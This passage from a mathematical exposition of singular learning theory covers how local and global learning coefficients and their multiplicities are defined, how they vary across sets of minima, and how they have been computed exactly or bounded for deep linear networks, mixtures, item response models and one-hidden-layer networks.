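The neighborhood need not be a ball. A small box or ellipsoid around w* contains one ball around w* and lies inside another. Both balls have the exponent λ(w*), so the box or ellipsoid does too. The local λ is therefore also invariant under smooth changes of coordinates, even though these can turn balls into other shapes.

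The same comparison of volumes limits how λ can vary from point to point. Let B be a ball around w* with exponent λ(w*), and let P be another point in its interior with the same loss. A small enough ball around P lies inside B, and its nearly optimal parameters are among those of B. Its volume therefore shrinks at least as fast, and

λ(P) ≥ λ(w*).

The coefficient can jump up as one moves from w* to nearby points in the optimal set, but it cannot drop. In the squaring network, it is 1/4 at the origin and along the line a = 0, and 1/2 everywhere else on the line b = 0.

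### The global coefficient is the smallest local one

The global coefficient λ of W is the minimum of λ(P) over all optimal parameters P. Some authors define the global threshold this way, including Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. If we instead define the coefficients using volumes, this equality is a theorem.

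To prove it, choose around every optimal point P a ball small enough to have the exponent λ(P). The optimal set W_0 is compact, so the interiors of finitely many of these balls, with centers P_1, …, P_N, cover it. On the part of W outside them, K − K_0 is continuous and never zero. It therefore has a positive minimum δ there, and for ε below δ every nearly optimal parameter lies in one of the N balls. Let V_i(ε) be the volume of the nearly optimal parameters in the i-th ball. Since the balls may overlap,

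max V_i(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V_1(ε) + … + V_N(ε) ≤ N · max V_i(ε).

For small ε, the ball with the smallest exponent has the largest volume, up to logarithmic factors and constants. V therefore has the same exponent as that ball, and λ is the smallest of λ(P_1), …, λ(P_N). An optimal point P that is not one of the centers cannot have a smaller λ(P), because its ball is part of W and so has volume at most V(ε). Lin proves the theorem through the zeta function, splitting the integral into finitely many pieces with smooth weights that add up to 1. The largest pole of the sum comes from the piece with the smallest threshold.

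N affects only the constant, but at a finite tolerance the constant can matter a great deal. Suppose a thousand separate regions each have volume ε, and another region has volume ε^(1/2). At ε = 0.0001, the thousand regions have a total volume of 0.1, and the single region has a volume of 0.01. The two volumes are equal at ε = 0.000001, and only below that is the region with the smaller exponent larger than the other thousand combined.

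By the theorem, the exponent over a ball of any size is the minimum of the local values at the optimal points inside it. This answers the question about the tanh network with a zero truth, where disks of radius 0.05 and 0.2 around the point (0.1, 0) contain different parts of the optimal set. K behaves like a²b², so the local value is 1/2 at every point of the two lines, including the crossing. Both disks therefore have the exponent 1/2, and the only difference is that the larger disk also has a logarithmic factor.

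At an optimal point on the edge of W, Lin counts only the part of the ball that lies inside W, which may raise the threshold there but cannot lower it. Graziani observes that for networks with a rescaling symmetry, the optimal set always reaches the edge. In the squaring network, for example, multiplying a by t and dividing b by t² doesn't change the function, but a large enough t moves the parameters outside any bounded region. If the most degenerate parameters lie only on the edge, the global coefficient may depend on the shape of W, as in Lin's two triangles. The local coefficient at an interior point does not depend on that shape.

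The theorem also explains why λ need not be lower when the set of functions that a network represents crosses itself. Two distant parameters may compute the same function, and the functions computed near one parameter may form a different sheet from those computed near the other. The sheets cross in the space of functions, but λ is a minimum of values that each depend on the neighborhood of a single parameter, and no such neighborhood contains the crossing.

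Any single optimal point gives an upper bound, λ ≤ λ(P). Finding λ exactly requires the values at all optimal points, because K can behave differently near different zeros (*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, 2024). Kurumadani therefore looks for bounds at points where the optimal set is smooth, as it is at most of its points (*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, 2024). One example is a mixture of two binomial distributions, each with two trials, where the true distribution is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. Around the point where both components have this probability and equal weight, the optimal set is a line, because changing the weights does not change the distribution. In suitable coordinates, K behaves like u² + v⁴ in the two directions away from the line, so the local value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, rather than the 1 it would be if K were quadratic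 in both. The dimension of the optimal set therefore does not determine the coefficient, even where the set is smooth.

The order of a function at a point is the lowest degree of any term in its Taylor series there. The threshold is not always smallest where the order is highest, so the order can't be relied on to locate the minimum in advance. Lin conjectures a relation between threshold and order that, according to Lin, would force the minimum over a set to occur at a point of highest order, but this consequence cannot hold in general for sets with several separate components. For example, the loss (x − 1)⁴(x² + y²)³ has order 6 at the origin, where its threshold is 1/3, but its minimum threshold is 1/4, on the line x = 1, where the order is only 4.

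### A ball fixed in advance

The dependence on radius shows up clearly in an example from Lau and colleagues, a two-parameter model with

K = (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴.

The optimal set consists of the line x = 1 and the isolated point (0, 0). Near any point of the line, the second factor lies between two positive constants, so K behaves like (x − 1)² and the local learning coefficient is 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1, so K is about r⁸, where r is the distance from the origin. The parameters there with K < ε fill a disk of radius about ε^(1/8) and area about πε^(1/4), so the coefficient is 1/4. The isolated point therefore has a lower coefficient than the line, even though a quadratic minimum in the plane has a coefficient of 1 at an isolated point and 1/2 along a line.

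Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such values exactly for any polynomial in two variables. It uses the Newton polygon, which is the convex hull of the points (i, j) for all terms xⁱyʲ in the expansion at the chosen point, together with everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal i = j enters this region at (δ, δ), the local value is 1/δ, provided the coordinates are suitable. At the origin of the example, the lowest terms have degree 8, the diagonal enters at (4, 4), and the value is 1/4. At (1, 0), with coordinates s = x − 1 and y, the lowest term is s², the diagonal enters at (2, 2), and the value is 1/2. Unsuitable coordinates give wrong answers. For (x − y)², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), which would give the value 1, but with y′ = y − x as a coordinate the loss is y′² and the value is 1/2. Much of the algorithm consists of finding such substitutions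 in a way that is certain to terminate.

The exponent for a disk of radius ρ around w* = (1, 0) depends on whether the disk reaches the origin. It is 1/2 if ρ is below 1, because the disk then contains only points of the line, and 1/4 if ρ is above 1, because the origin lies inside. The exponent is also 1/4 at ρ = 1, where the origin is on the edge of the disk and slightly less than half of each small disk around the origin counts. At ε = 10⁻¹², the nearly optimal area is about 0.0000025 for ρ = 0.9 and about 0.0031 for ρ = 2.

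All of these disks satisfy the condition that w* has the lowest loss in the ball, because K is zero at w* and never negative. That condition alone therefore does not determine λ(w*). The definition also needs the words "for every sufficiently small ball". Restatements of the definition, such as the one in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, likewise require only that w* be a minimizer on its ball.

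The second condition of Lau and colleagues, that w* be at least as degenerate as any equal-loss point in the ball, has the same effect as those words. The early version of their paper lists it among the hypotheses on w*, and a later version assumes it only for the free energy formula. Murfet and colleagues had made a similar assumption in 2020. Because λ(P) ≥ λ(w*), the condition holds at every local minimum when the ball is small enough, so it restricts the ball and excludes no parameters. It can fail if the ball is fixed beforehand. With ρ = 2 in the example, the free energy of the disk grows like ¼ log n, while the formula with λ(w*) = 1/2 predicts ½ log n. If K replaces the training loss and the prior is uniform, then at n = 10,000 the neighborhood of the origin already has about ten times the posterior mass of the line.

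### Lower losses and the safe radius

The definition fails if the interior of the ball contains a point P with L(P) = L(w*) − Δ for some Δ > 0. As at the saddle of the tanh network, V(ε) then stays above a positive constant as ε → 0, so log V(ε)/log ε tends to zero. The zeta function would involve complex powers of negative numbers. The free energy of the ball falls below nL_n(w*) by roughly nΔ, which, as n grows, exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Measuring the excess loss from the lowest point in the ball fixes all three forms of the definition, but the resulting coefficient describes that point instead of w*.

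The ball must therefore be small enough to exclude every point with lower loss and every point with equal loss that is more degenerate. At a local minimum such a radius always exists, but the proof gives no value for it, and no single radius works for every point in the optimal set. At the point (a, 0) of the squaring network, the ball must not reach the line where the input weight is zero, so its radius must be less than |a|. If training stops at a = 0.01, a radius of 0.02 is too large. Choosing a radius for a real network would require knowing where the nearby minimizers are and how degenerate each one is, and there is no rule for determining either. In practice, Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian pull toward w*, and they leave open which strengths of the pull recover λ(w*).

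A radius that is safe in the limit may also be too large for the available data. The disk of radius 0.9 around (1, 0) excludes the origin but comes within 0.1 of it, and at the disk's nearest point to the origin, K is only about 8 × 10⁻⁹. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the nearly optimal area in the disk is about 0.10 on the side toward the origin and 0.025 along the line. Only the area along the line remains once ε is below 8 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a sample of more than a hundred million.

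## The multiplicity and the log log n term

Two neighborhoods can have the same learning coefficient while the ratio of their volumes of nearly optimal parameters grows without limit. This happens with the two disks around (0.1, 0) in the tanh network, because only the larger disk has a logarithmic factor in its volume. The multiplicity m sets the power of that logarithm. It is also the order of the zeta function's largest pole, and the largest number of coordinates in one patch of a resolution that tie for the smallest ratio.

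### The volume around a crossing

The simplest loss with m = 2 is x²y². On the square from −1 to 1, a parameter is within tolerance when |xy| < √ε. In the quadrant where x and y are both positive, y can take any value up to 1 if x is below √ε, and any value up to √ε/x otherwise. The area in this quadrant is therefore √ε plus the integral of √ε/x from x = √ε to x = 1, and the four quadrants together have

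V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the integral of 1/x. Between x = 1/2 and x = 1, the nearly optimal area is √ε log 2. It is the same between x = 1/4 and x = 1/2, where the strip is half as long and twice as wide. Each further halving of x adds the same area until x reaches √ε, and the number of halvings is proportional to log(1/ε). For x²y⁴, each halving of y adds twice as much area as the one before, so the last few halvings contribute most of the total and there is no logarithm.

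The zeta function of x²y², with respect to plain area, is 4/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. Each tied coordinate in a patch contributes one factor with a pole at −λ, so the order of the pole is the number of tied coordinates. Contributions from different patches add, so they do not raise the order. For example, when the true function is tanh(x), the tanh network has two separate minima with the same coefficient. The second minimum doubles the volume, but m stays 1.

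To get from the pole to the free energy, suppose that the density of states v(t) contains the term t^(λ−1)(−log t)^(m−1). Its Mellin transform is (m−1)!/(z+λ)^m, with a pole of order m. In the Laplace transform, the substitution t = s/n turns −log t into log n − log s. Most of the integral comes from s of order 1, where log n is much the larger of the two for large n. Hence

Z(n) ≈ C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

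and taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m−1) log log n. For x²y² the result is Z(n) ≈ 1.77 (log n + 1.96)/√n. Lau and colleagues include the log log n term in an appendix, but their main text describes everything after λ(w*) log n as smaller than log log n, which is true only if m(w*) = 1.

At a point (a, 0) with a > 0, the loss x²y² is close to a²y². Take a small box around this point that extends from a − r to a + r in the x direction, with r less than a. For small ε its nearly optimal area is

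2√ε log[(a + r)/(a − r)],

a pure power of ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The constant tends to infinity as the edge of the box approaches the origin. Once the box contains the origin, log(1/ε) takes the constant's place.

### Products, sums and corners

Lin's rules for losses in separate variables also give the multiplicity. If two losses have multiplicities m_1 and m_2, their sum has multiplicity m_1 + m_2 − 1. Their product has the multiplicity of the factor with the smaller learning coefficient, or m_1 + m_2 if the coefficients are equal.

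The product rule applies to a chain of M linear layers with one unit each and no biases, which computes w_1w_2⋯w_M x. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to w_1²w_2²⋯w_M². Each factor has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 1, so at the origin m = M and λ = 1/2, whatever the depth. At an optimal point where only k of the weights are zero, the other weights are nearly constant near that point, so m = k.

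For two parameters, one can often find m from the Newton polygon. Lin (2012), in *Useful Facts about RLCT*, states that for functions satisfying a nondegeneracy condition, m is 2 if the diagonal enters the polygon at a corner and 1 if it enters along an edge. The losses x²y² and x⁴ + y⁴ both have λ = 1/2, and in both cases the diagonal enters at (2, 2). This point is a corner for x²y², so m = 2, but for x⁴ + y⁴ it is the middle of the edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4), so m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the nearly optimal area is 0.22 for x²y² and 0.037 for x⁴ + y⁴.

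### Ordering the pairs

Lin orders pairs (λ, m) by increasing λ, and pairs with the same λ by decreasing m. For large n, this order sorts them by increasing λ log n − (m−1) log log n. It also sorts them by decreasing volume of nearly optimal parameters. Aoyagi accordingly calls an optimal parameter most efficient when it has the smallest λ and, among those with that λ, the largest m.

The global pair is the first of the local pairs in this order. Its λ is the smallest coefficient at any optimal point, and its m is the largest multiplicity among the optimal points with that coefficient, which is how Kurumadani defines the global m. The covering argument that identified the global λ also works for pairs, because the number of balls changes only the constant.

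The comparison of balls that gave λ(P) ≥ λ(w*) also shows that no nearby point with the same loss has a pair that comes before the pair of w*. If λ is the same at such a point as at w*, m must be the same or lower. For example, the loss x²y² has m = 2 at the origin and m = 1 elsewhere on the axes. If λ is higher, m may be higher too. The loss x²y²z⁴ has the pair (1/4, 1) at the origin and (1/2, 2) at the other points of the z-axis.

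A ball small enough to give the right λ may still give the wrong m. In the tanh network, the disk of radius 0.2 around (0.1, 0) satisfies Lau and colleagues' condition on equal-loss parameters, which concerns only λ. But the disk's free energy contains a −log log n term that comes from the origin, while m is 1 at (0.1, 0). For m to be right as well, the ball must exclude every equal-loss point whose pair (λ, m) comes earlier in the order.

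The order describes the limit ε → 0, and at realistic tolerances the volumes can be reversed. For example, on the same five-dimensional cube, the loss w_1²w_2²w_3²w_4²w_5² has the pair (1/2, 5) and the loss w_1⁴ has the pair (1/4, 1), so w_1⁴ comes first in the order. Yet at ε = 10⁻⁶, 18 percent of the cube is within tolerance for the first loss and only 3 percent for w_1⁴. The volume for w_1⁴ is larger only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

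### What happens if m is ignored

One way to measure λ is to plot log V against log ε and take the slope. For x²y² the slope is

½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)),

which is 0.39 at ε = 10⁻³ and 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶. The measured exponent is too low, and it improves so slowly that it comes within 0.01 of the true value only when ε is near 10⁻⁴³. If one knows that m = 2, dividing the volume by log(1/ε) before taking the slope removes most of the error. The slopes are then 0.53 and 0.51.

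With more tied coordinates the error is larger. For the product of M squared weights on the cube from −1 to 1, the volume is

V(ε) = 2^M √ε (1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2! + … + ℓ^(M−1)/(M−1)!), where ℓ = ½ log(1/ε).

The table gives the slopes for several values of M. The true exponent is 1/2 in every row.

| Weights M (equal to m) | Slope at ε = 10⁻³ | Slope at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Slope at ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
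| 2 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

In the last row, 99.7 percent of the cube is already within tolerance at ε = 10⁻³, so the slope there mostly reflects the size of the cube.

Estimates from a posterior have the same bias. The estimator of Lau and colleagues samples parameters near w* from a tempered posterior and multiplies their average rise in training loss by nβ. If K replaces the training loss, this product is the slope of −log Z against log(nβ), which is approximately

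λ − (m−1)/log(nβ).

For x²y² and nβ = 10⁶, a more exact calculation gives 0.44 instead of 0.5. Noise and the Gaussian pull toward w* also affect the result.

The multiplicity also slightly lowers the prediction error. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* gives the expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction as λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n), plus smaller terms. With λ = 1/2, m = 2 and a million samples, the correction reduces the leading term by about 14 percent.

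### Known values in particular models

Many of the exact results have m = 1. Kurumadani calls a model semi-regular if its Fisher matrix has positive rank r at the chosen optimal parameter. If the log density ratio of such a model has no terms below order k in the other d − r directions, and its terms of order k are suitably independent of the first-order terms in the r directions, then λ = r/2 + (d−r)/(2k) and m = 1. The loss then behaves like a sum with no products of different coordinates, such as x² + y⁴.

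For networks with polynomial activations, Graziani proves that m = 1 whenever the derivative of the map from weights to functions has maximal rank at every parameter that reproduces the true function. Where the rank drops, m can still be 1. This happens in the squaring network when the true function is zero, because its two ratios, 1/4 and 1/2, differ. If the activation is linear instead, both ratios are 1/2 and m = 2. Deep linear networks can have large multiplicities, since Aoyagi's formula is m = a(ℓ−a) + 1, where the integers a and ℓ depend on the layer widths and the rank of the true map.

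Large multiplicities also occur outside neural networks. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, study a model of test answers in which the log odds that respondent i answers item j correctly are a_j(θ_i − b_j). Here θ_i is the respondent's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the item separates strong respondents from weak ones. They fix one ability at zero to remove a redundant shift and treat all other quantities as parameters. Each observation is a complete table of all respondents' answers.

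Suppose all abilities are zero and at least one a_j is nonzero. An item with a_j = b_j = 0 contributes a term like a_j²b_j² to K, which has learning coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2. By the sum rule, S such items raise the multiplicity m from 1 to S + 1. The Fisher matrix does not determine m, because it captures only the second-order terms of K and a_j²b_j² has none.

Suppose 10 respondents take a test with 20 items. On any given item, all respondents have the same true chance of answering correctly, and this chance is 1/2 on 15 of the items but not on the other five. The formulas of Suzuki and colleagues then give λ = 14.5 and m = 16. At n = 1000, λ log n is about 100 and (m−1) log log n is about 29, so leaving out the second term would be a serious error. If the chance is 1/2 on all 20 items, λ falls to 10 and m to 1.

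### Estimating m from data

*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proposes estimating λ from the variance of the log-likelihood in a tempered posterior and leaves the estimation of m to future work. The omission matters for sBIC, a model selection score by Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer that multiplies the maximum likelihood by (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ. When the exact values are unknown, Drton and Plummer use an upper bound for λ and set m = 1. Both substitutions lower a singular model's score. Imai's version of the score uses the estimated λ and omits the (log n)^(m−1) factor.

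Imai also estimates λ for linear networks with one hidden layer, varying the number of hidden units and the rank of the true map. Aoyagi's formula gives m = 2 in the six cases where these two numbers have an odd sum. The estimates in those cases are too low by 0.23 on average, for true values between 8 and 17. In the four cases where the network has more hidden units than it needs but m is 1, they are too low by 0.16. The error is larger when m is 2, as expected, but multiplicity cannot be its only source.

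Finding m from the free energy is hard because log log n grows so slowly. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises it by log 2, or about 0.69. In the one-parameter Gaussian example, the random part of the free energy has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so we could not reliably distinguish m = 1 from m = 2 using a single dataset of each size, even if λ were known exactly.

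## Exact calculations: how the coefficient varies across a set of minima

The pair (λ, m) is defined at a single parameter, so two parameters that compute the same function can have different pairs. In the squaring network, for example, λ was 1/2 or 1/4 depending on which weight was zero. Mathematicians have worked out how λ changes across the whole optimal set for a few families of models, but have only upper bounds for others.

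### A plane and a line

Take a linear network with two inputs u₁ and u₂, one hidden unit and one output. Its input weights are y and z, its output weight is x, and it computes x(yu₁ + zu₂). If the truth is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, then

K = ½x²(y² + z²).

The optimal set consists of the plane x = 0, where the hidden unit is disconnected from the output, and the line y = z = 0, where the hidden unit receives no input. The plane and the line meet at the origin.

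Near a point of the line with x ≠ 0, x² is almost constant, so K behaves like y² + z² and λ = 1. Near a point of the plane other than the origin, y² + z² is almost constant, so K behaves like x² and λ = 1/2. At the origin, the product rule gives the smaller of the two factors' coefficients, 1/2 and 1, so λ = 1/2. Since these coefficients differ, m = 1 there, as it is everywhere else in the optimal set.

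In the squaring network, parameters with a zero input weight had the lower coefficient. Here, parameters with a zero output weight have the lower coefficient, because removing the hidden unit's contribution requires setting either two input weights or just one output weight to zero.

The difference is large in terms of volume. In the cylinder where |x| ≤ 1 and y² + z² ≤ 1, the parameters with x²(y² + z²) < ε have volume

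V(ε) = 4π√ε − 2πε.

At ε = 0.0001 this is about 0.125. The part with |x| > ½ that surrounds the line has volume 2πε, or about 0.0006, which is about 200 times smaller. If ε is reduced by a factor of 100, the ratio between the two volumes grows to about 2,000.

Whether λ varies across the minima depends on the true function. If the true function is u₁, the optimal parameters satisfy xy = 1 and z = 0, and they form a smooth curve that never reaches x = 0. K curves upward in two directions at each point on this curve, so λ = 1 everywhere on it.

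### How the pieces fit together

λ(P) is the smallest ratio among the finitely many resolution surfaces whose images contain P, as in the argument that all small balls agree. So the optimal set splits into finitely many pieces, with λ constant on each. Because the images are closed, the optimal points with λ ≤ c form a closed set for any number c.

If λ equals c along a path of optimal parameters up to its endpoint, then λ is at most c at the endpoint. In the example, λ is 1 along the line and drops to 1/2 at the origin. A path within the plane can reach the origin with λ equal to 1/2 throughout, so a point where parts of the optimal set cross need not be more degenerate than every optimal parameter near it.

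With two parameters and a polynomial K, λ is easy to find at all but finitely many zeros of K. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues split K into powers of factors with no repeated parts. At a smooth zero of a factor that appears to the power k, λ = 1/k. Their algorithm treats the remaining points one at a time, in a number of steps that grows at most quadratically with the degree of K. In the squaring network, only the origin needs a separate calculation. They also apply the method to polynomial networks that repeat their weights, which can be made deeper while keeping only two parameters.

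### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn. It can compute only linear maps, but its set of optimal parameters is complicated. Aoyagi has found the learning coefficient for every choice of layer widths and every true map.

Let H_1, …, H_(L+1) be the widths of all the layers, including the input and the output, and let r be the rank of the true map. The excess width of layer s is e_s = H_s − r. The formula uses only the layers with the smallest excess widths. Select ℓ + 1 of them, with total excess S, so that S ≥ ℓe_s for every selected layer and S < ℓe_s for every other layer. Let q be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (q−1)ℓ. Then

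λ = ½[r(H_1 + H_(L+1)) − r²] + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼Σe_s² + a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ),

where the sum runs over the selected layers, and m = a(ℓ−a) + 1. The first term is half the number of parameters needed to describe a matrix of rank r. The other terms come from the surplus width. If each layer also has biases, they act together as a single bias on the output, so λ rises by half the number of outputs and m stays the same.

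In the example, the widths are 2, 1 and 1 and the rank is zero, so the excess widths are also 2, 1 and 1. Selecting only the two narrow layers gives ℓ = 1 and S = 2. This selection fails because S must be less than the remaining excess width, which is 2. The selection therefore includes all three layers, with ℓ = 2, S = 4, q = 2 and a = 2. The formula gives λ = 16/8 − 6/4 = 1/2 and m = 1, which matches the direct calculation.

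This is the global value, the smallest of the local ones, so the formula does not give the value λ = 1 on the line. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) analyzes the geometry on which the local values depend. Suppose the true map is zero. Changing the basis in every layer multiplies the weight matrices by invertible matrices, so a zero product stays zero. Near a parameter with zero product, this changes K by at most a bounded factor, so λ stays the same. An orbit is the set of parameters reachable from a given one by such changes of basis. There are finitely many orbits, each identified by the ranks of the weight matrices and of all products of consecutive weight matrices.

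The pairs of 2×2 matrices with product zero form six orbits. The local learning coefficients below follow from choosing suitable coordinates near a point of each orbit. Aoyagi's formula gives the value in the last row.

| Rank of first matrix | Rank of second matrix | K near the point behaves like | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a sum of four squares | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | a sum of four squares | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | a sum of three squares | 3/2 |
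| 1 | 0 | two squares plus x²(y² + z²) | 3/2 |
| 0 | 1 | two squares plus x²(y² + z²) | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | the squared size of the whole product | 3/2 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the plane-and-line example reappears inside a larger network. It contributes 1/2, and the two squares contribute 1.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also show that the global λ given by Aoyagi's formula is half the codimension of the optimal set. The codimension is the number of independent conditions that define the set's largest piece. For two 2×2 matrices, the largest piece has dimension 5 in a space of dimension 8, so λ = 3/2. For a general analytic loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, although its optimal set has codimension 1. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also prove that the global λ does not depend on the order of the widths, although the order affects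 both the number of parameters and the pieces of the optimal set. If the widths 2, 1, 1 become 1, 2, 1, the network has four weights instead of three, and K is proportional to (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)². The global λ is still 1/2, but now every optimal parameter has this value.

Lau and colleagues remark that they do not expect the coefficient to differ much among the global minima of a deep linear network. How far this is right depends on the rank of the true map. Consider ten 100×100 matrices. At an optimal parameter where nine of them are invertible, K behaves like a sum of 10,000 squares, so λ = 5,000. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest value:

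| Rank of the true map | Smallest λ | λ where nine matrices are invertible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,750 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 4,437.5 | 5,000 |
| 90 | 4,977.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The remark is accurate when the true map has nearly full rank, but the values differ by a factor of 1.8 when the true map is zero.

At an arbitrary optimal parameter, Aoyagi's value is only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient, which matters for sampling tests that use it as the correct answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, therefore compute the exact local value from the ranks at the chosen parameter. This requires solving a sequence of integer optimization problems, which limits them to networks of about 10,000 parameters. At the most degenerate parameters, Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value, so there they use networks of up to 100 million parameters.

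### Parameters that count as fractions

For nonlinear models, *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* gives a formula for the exact local value when the model is semi-regular. In this formula, 2λ is the sum of 1 for each of the r parameters that appear at first order in the log density ratio and 1/k for each of the others, which appear only at order k. The formula's conditions can be checked by showing that certain derivatives are linearly independent, without expanding K or taking expectations.

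The conditions hold only if no other parameter near the chosen one is optimal, which is rarely true in a neural network. Kurumadani removes this restriction at points where the optimal set is smooth, by holding the coordinates along the set constant and applying the same formula to the remaining ones. The result is the exact local coefficient at the chosen point and an upper bound on the global λ.

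The binomial mixture from earlier shows what lies beyond such a point. Write the model as

(1−v)·Bin(2, ½+s) + v·Bin(2, ½+t),

where v is the weight of the second component and the truth is Bin(2, ½). The distribution depends only on the average success probability and the average of its square. With u = (1−v)s + vt as a coordinate, K therefore behaves like

u² + v²t⁴

for v near zero. Where both components match the truth and v is positive, K behaves like u² + t⁴, and λ = 3/4, the value that Kurumadani found at v = ½. There is also a second line of optimal parameters, where the second component has zero weight and so t can be anything. There K behaves like u² + v², and λ = 1. The two lines meet at v = t = 0, where λ is 3/4 again. Both are one-dimensional and smooth away from this point. Their values differ because a mismatch in t enters K at fourth order on the first line, while v enters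 at second order on the other. Exchanging the two components gives the same values near v = 1. Every optimal parameter is now covered, so the global value is exactly 3/4.

### Networks with one hidden layer

The bounds for neural networks can be far too high at smooth points. In 2026, Kurumadani derived bounds at a class of singular points of networks with one hidden layer, which he calls three-layer networks, counting the input and output layers.

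Such a network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and the true function needs only H* of the hidden units. The activation function must be analytic and equal to zero at zero. At the parameter where the remaining H − H* units have all their input and output weights equal to zero, the bound depends on which derivatives of the activation function are nonzero at zero. For tanh, these are the odd-order derivatives.

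Take one input, one output, 100 hidden tanh units and a true function of zero. Near the origin, the output is a power series in x whose coefficient of x^j is proportional to the sum of a_i b_i^j, where b_i and a_i are the input and output weights of unit i. Restrict all the input weights to sizes below τ = ε^(1/38). This reduces the volume by a factor of ε^(100/38). The coefficients with j of 19 or more are then automatically of size √ε or less. Each of the nine smaller odd j confines one combination of the output weights to a width of about √ε/τ^j, which is ε^(1/2 − j/38). Multiplying everything together gives

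ε^(100/38 + 90/38) = ε⁵.

So λ ≤ 5, while half the number of weights is 100. With one input, Kurumadani's bound at this kind of point equals the exact value Aoyagi derived in 2009, so λ is exactly 5 at the origin.

Other parameters that compute the zero function have a far higher coefficient. Suppose all output weights are zero and the input weights are nonzero with 100 different absolute values. The 100 hidden units then compute linearly independent functions, K is a positive definite quadratic form in the 100 output weights, and λ = 50. The coefficient can therefore differ by a factor of ten between two optimal parameters. However, the higher value applies only in the limit of extremely large samples. The 100 functions are so close to being linearly dependent that K is almost flat in many directions, and no realistic sample would be large enough to detect its curvature there.

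Kurumadani states the general bound as a shopping rule. The prices are the orders m_s of the nonzero derivatives. The stock at price m_s is M times the number of monomials of degree m_s in the N inputs. The budget is N(H−H*), the number of input weights of the surplus units, and a buyer wants at most M(H−H*) items, the number of their output weights. Let Q be the quantity bought, cheapest items first and fractions allowed. Then

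2λ ≤ (M + N)H* + Q.

In the example, a budget of 100 buys exactly one item at each of the ten prices 1, 3, …, 19, so Q = 10.

When the true function uses some hidden units, a surplus unit can also have a zero output weight and copy the input weight of a useful unit. With one input and one output, a tanh network with one useful unit and two surplus units has λ = 5/3 where the surplus units have zero weights, and the bound is 3/2 where they are copies. With more than nine surplus tanh units, the zero weights give the smaller bound instead. For the swish activation, x/(1 + e^(−x)), this happens with more than 17 surplus units. For tanh, the smaller of the two bounds equals the known global coefficient.

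With several inputs, the rule gives only an upper bound in general. Its proof uses a region where a certain matrix, built from the input weights, has full rank, and the coefficient may be smaller where the rank drops. This happens when the activation is linear, the truth is zero and both weight matrices are 2×2. The bound at the origin is then 2, the value of λ where one matrix is invertible, but λ at the origin is 3/2 (see the table of orbits). The bound misses the volume near input matrices of rank 1. For d×d matrices with d even, the bound at the origin is d²/2 and the true value is 3d²/8.

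The method covers polynomial activations only when the true function needs no hidden units, and Kurumadani leaves deeper networks to future work. The method does not cover ReLU networks because ReLU is not analytic. Aoyagi treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the inputs into regions where the network is linear.

### Polynomial networks without spare neurons

In every network so far where λ varied across the optimal set, a smaller network could also compute the true function. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for deep networks whose activation is a fixed power. They call a parameter a subnetwork if at least one neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are a multiple of another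 neuron's in the same layer. Removing such a neuron, and adjusting the remaining weights if necessary, leaves the function unchanged. If the power is high enough, the derivative of the map from weights to functions loses rank exactly at the subnetworks.

The proof requires a power above 9(D(D−1))^(L−1), where D is the largest layer width and L is the number of weight matrices. The power must be at least 19 for L = 2 and D = 2, and above 6.5 million for L = 4 and D = 10, so the theorem does not cover commonly used activations.

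Kohn and colleagues also equate the local coefficient with half the rank, assuming that the quadratic approximation to K is exact. Without that assumption, half the rank is a lower bound. In the squaring network, at points where the input weight is zero and the output weight is not, the rank is zero but λ = 1/4.

A different kind of singularity can occur in the set of functions that a polynomial network can compute, rather than in its weights. This set is a geometric object that may have a crossing or a cusp. Until recently, all known singular points of this kind were functions that a smaller network could also compute. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, found others at which every neuron is active and none is redundant, even in a network with two hidden layers of width two and a quadratic activation. One might expect λ to drop at such a function,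 since singular models generally have low coefficients.

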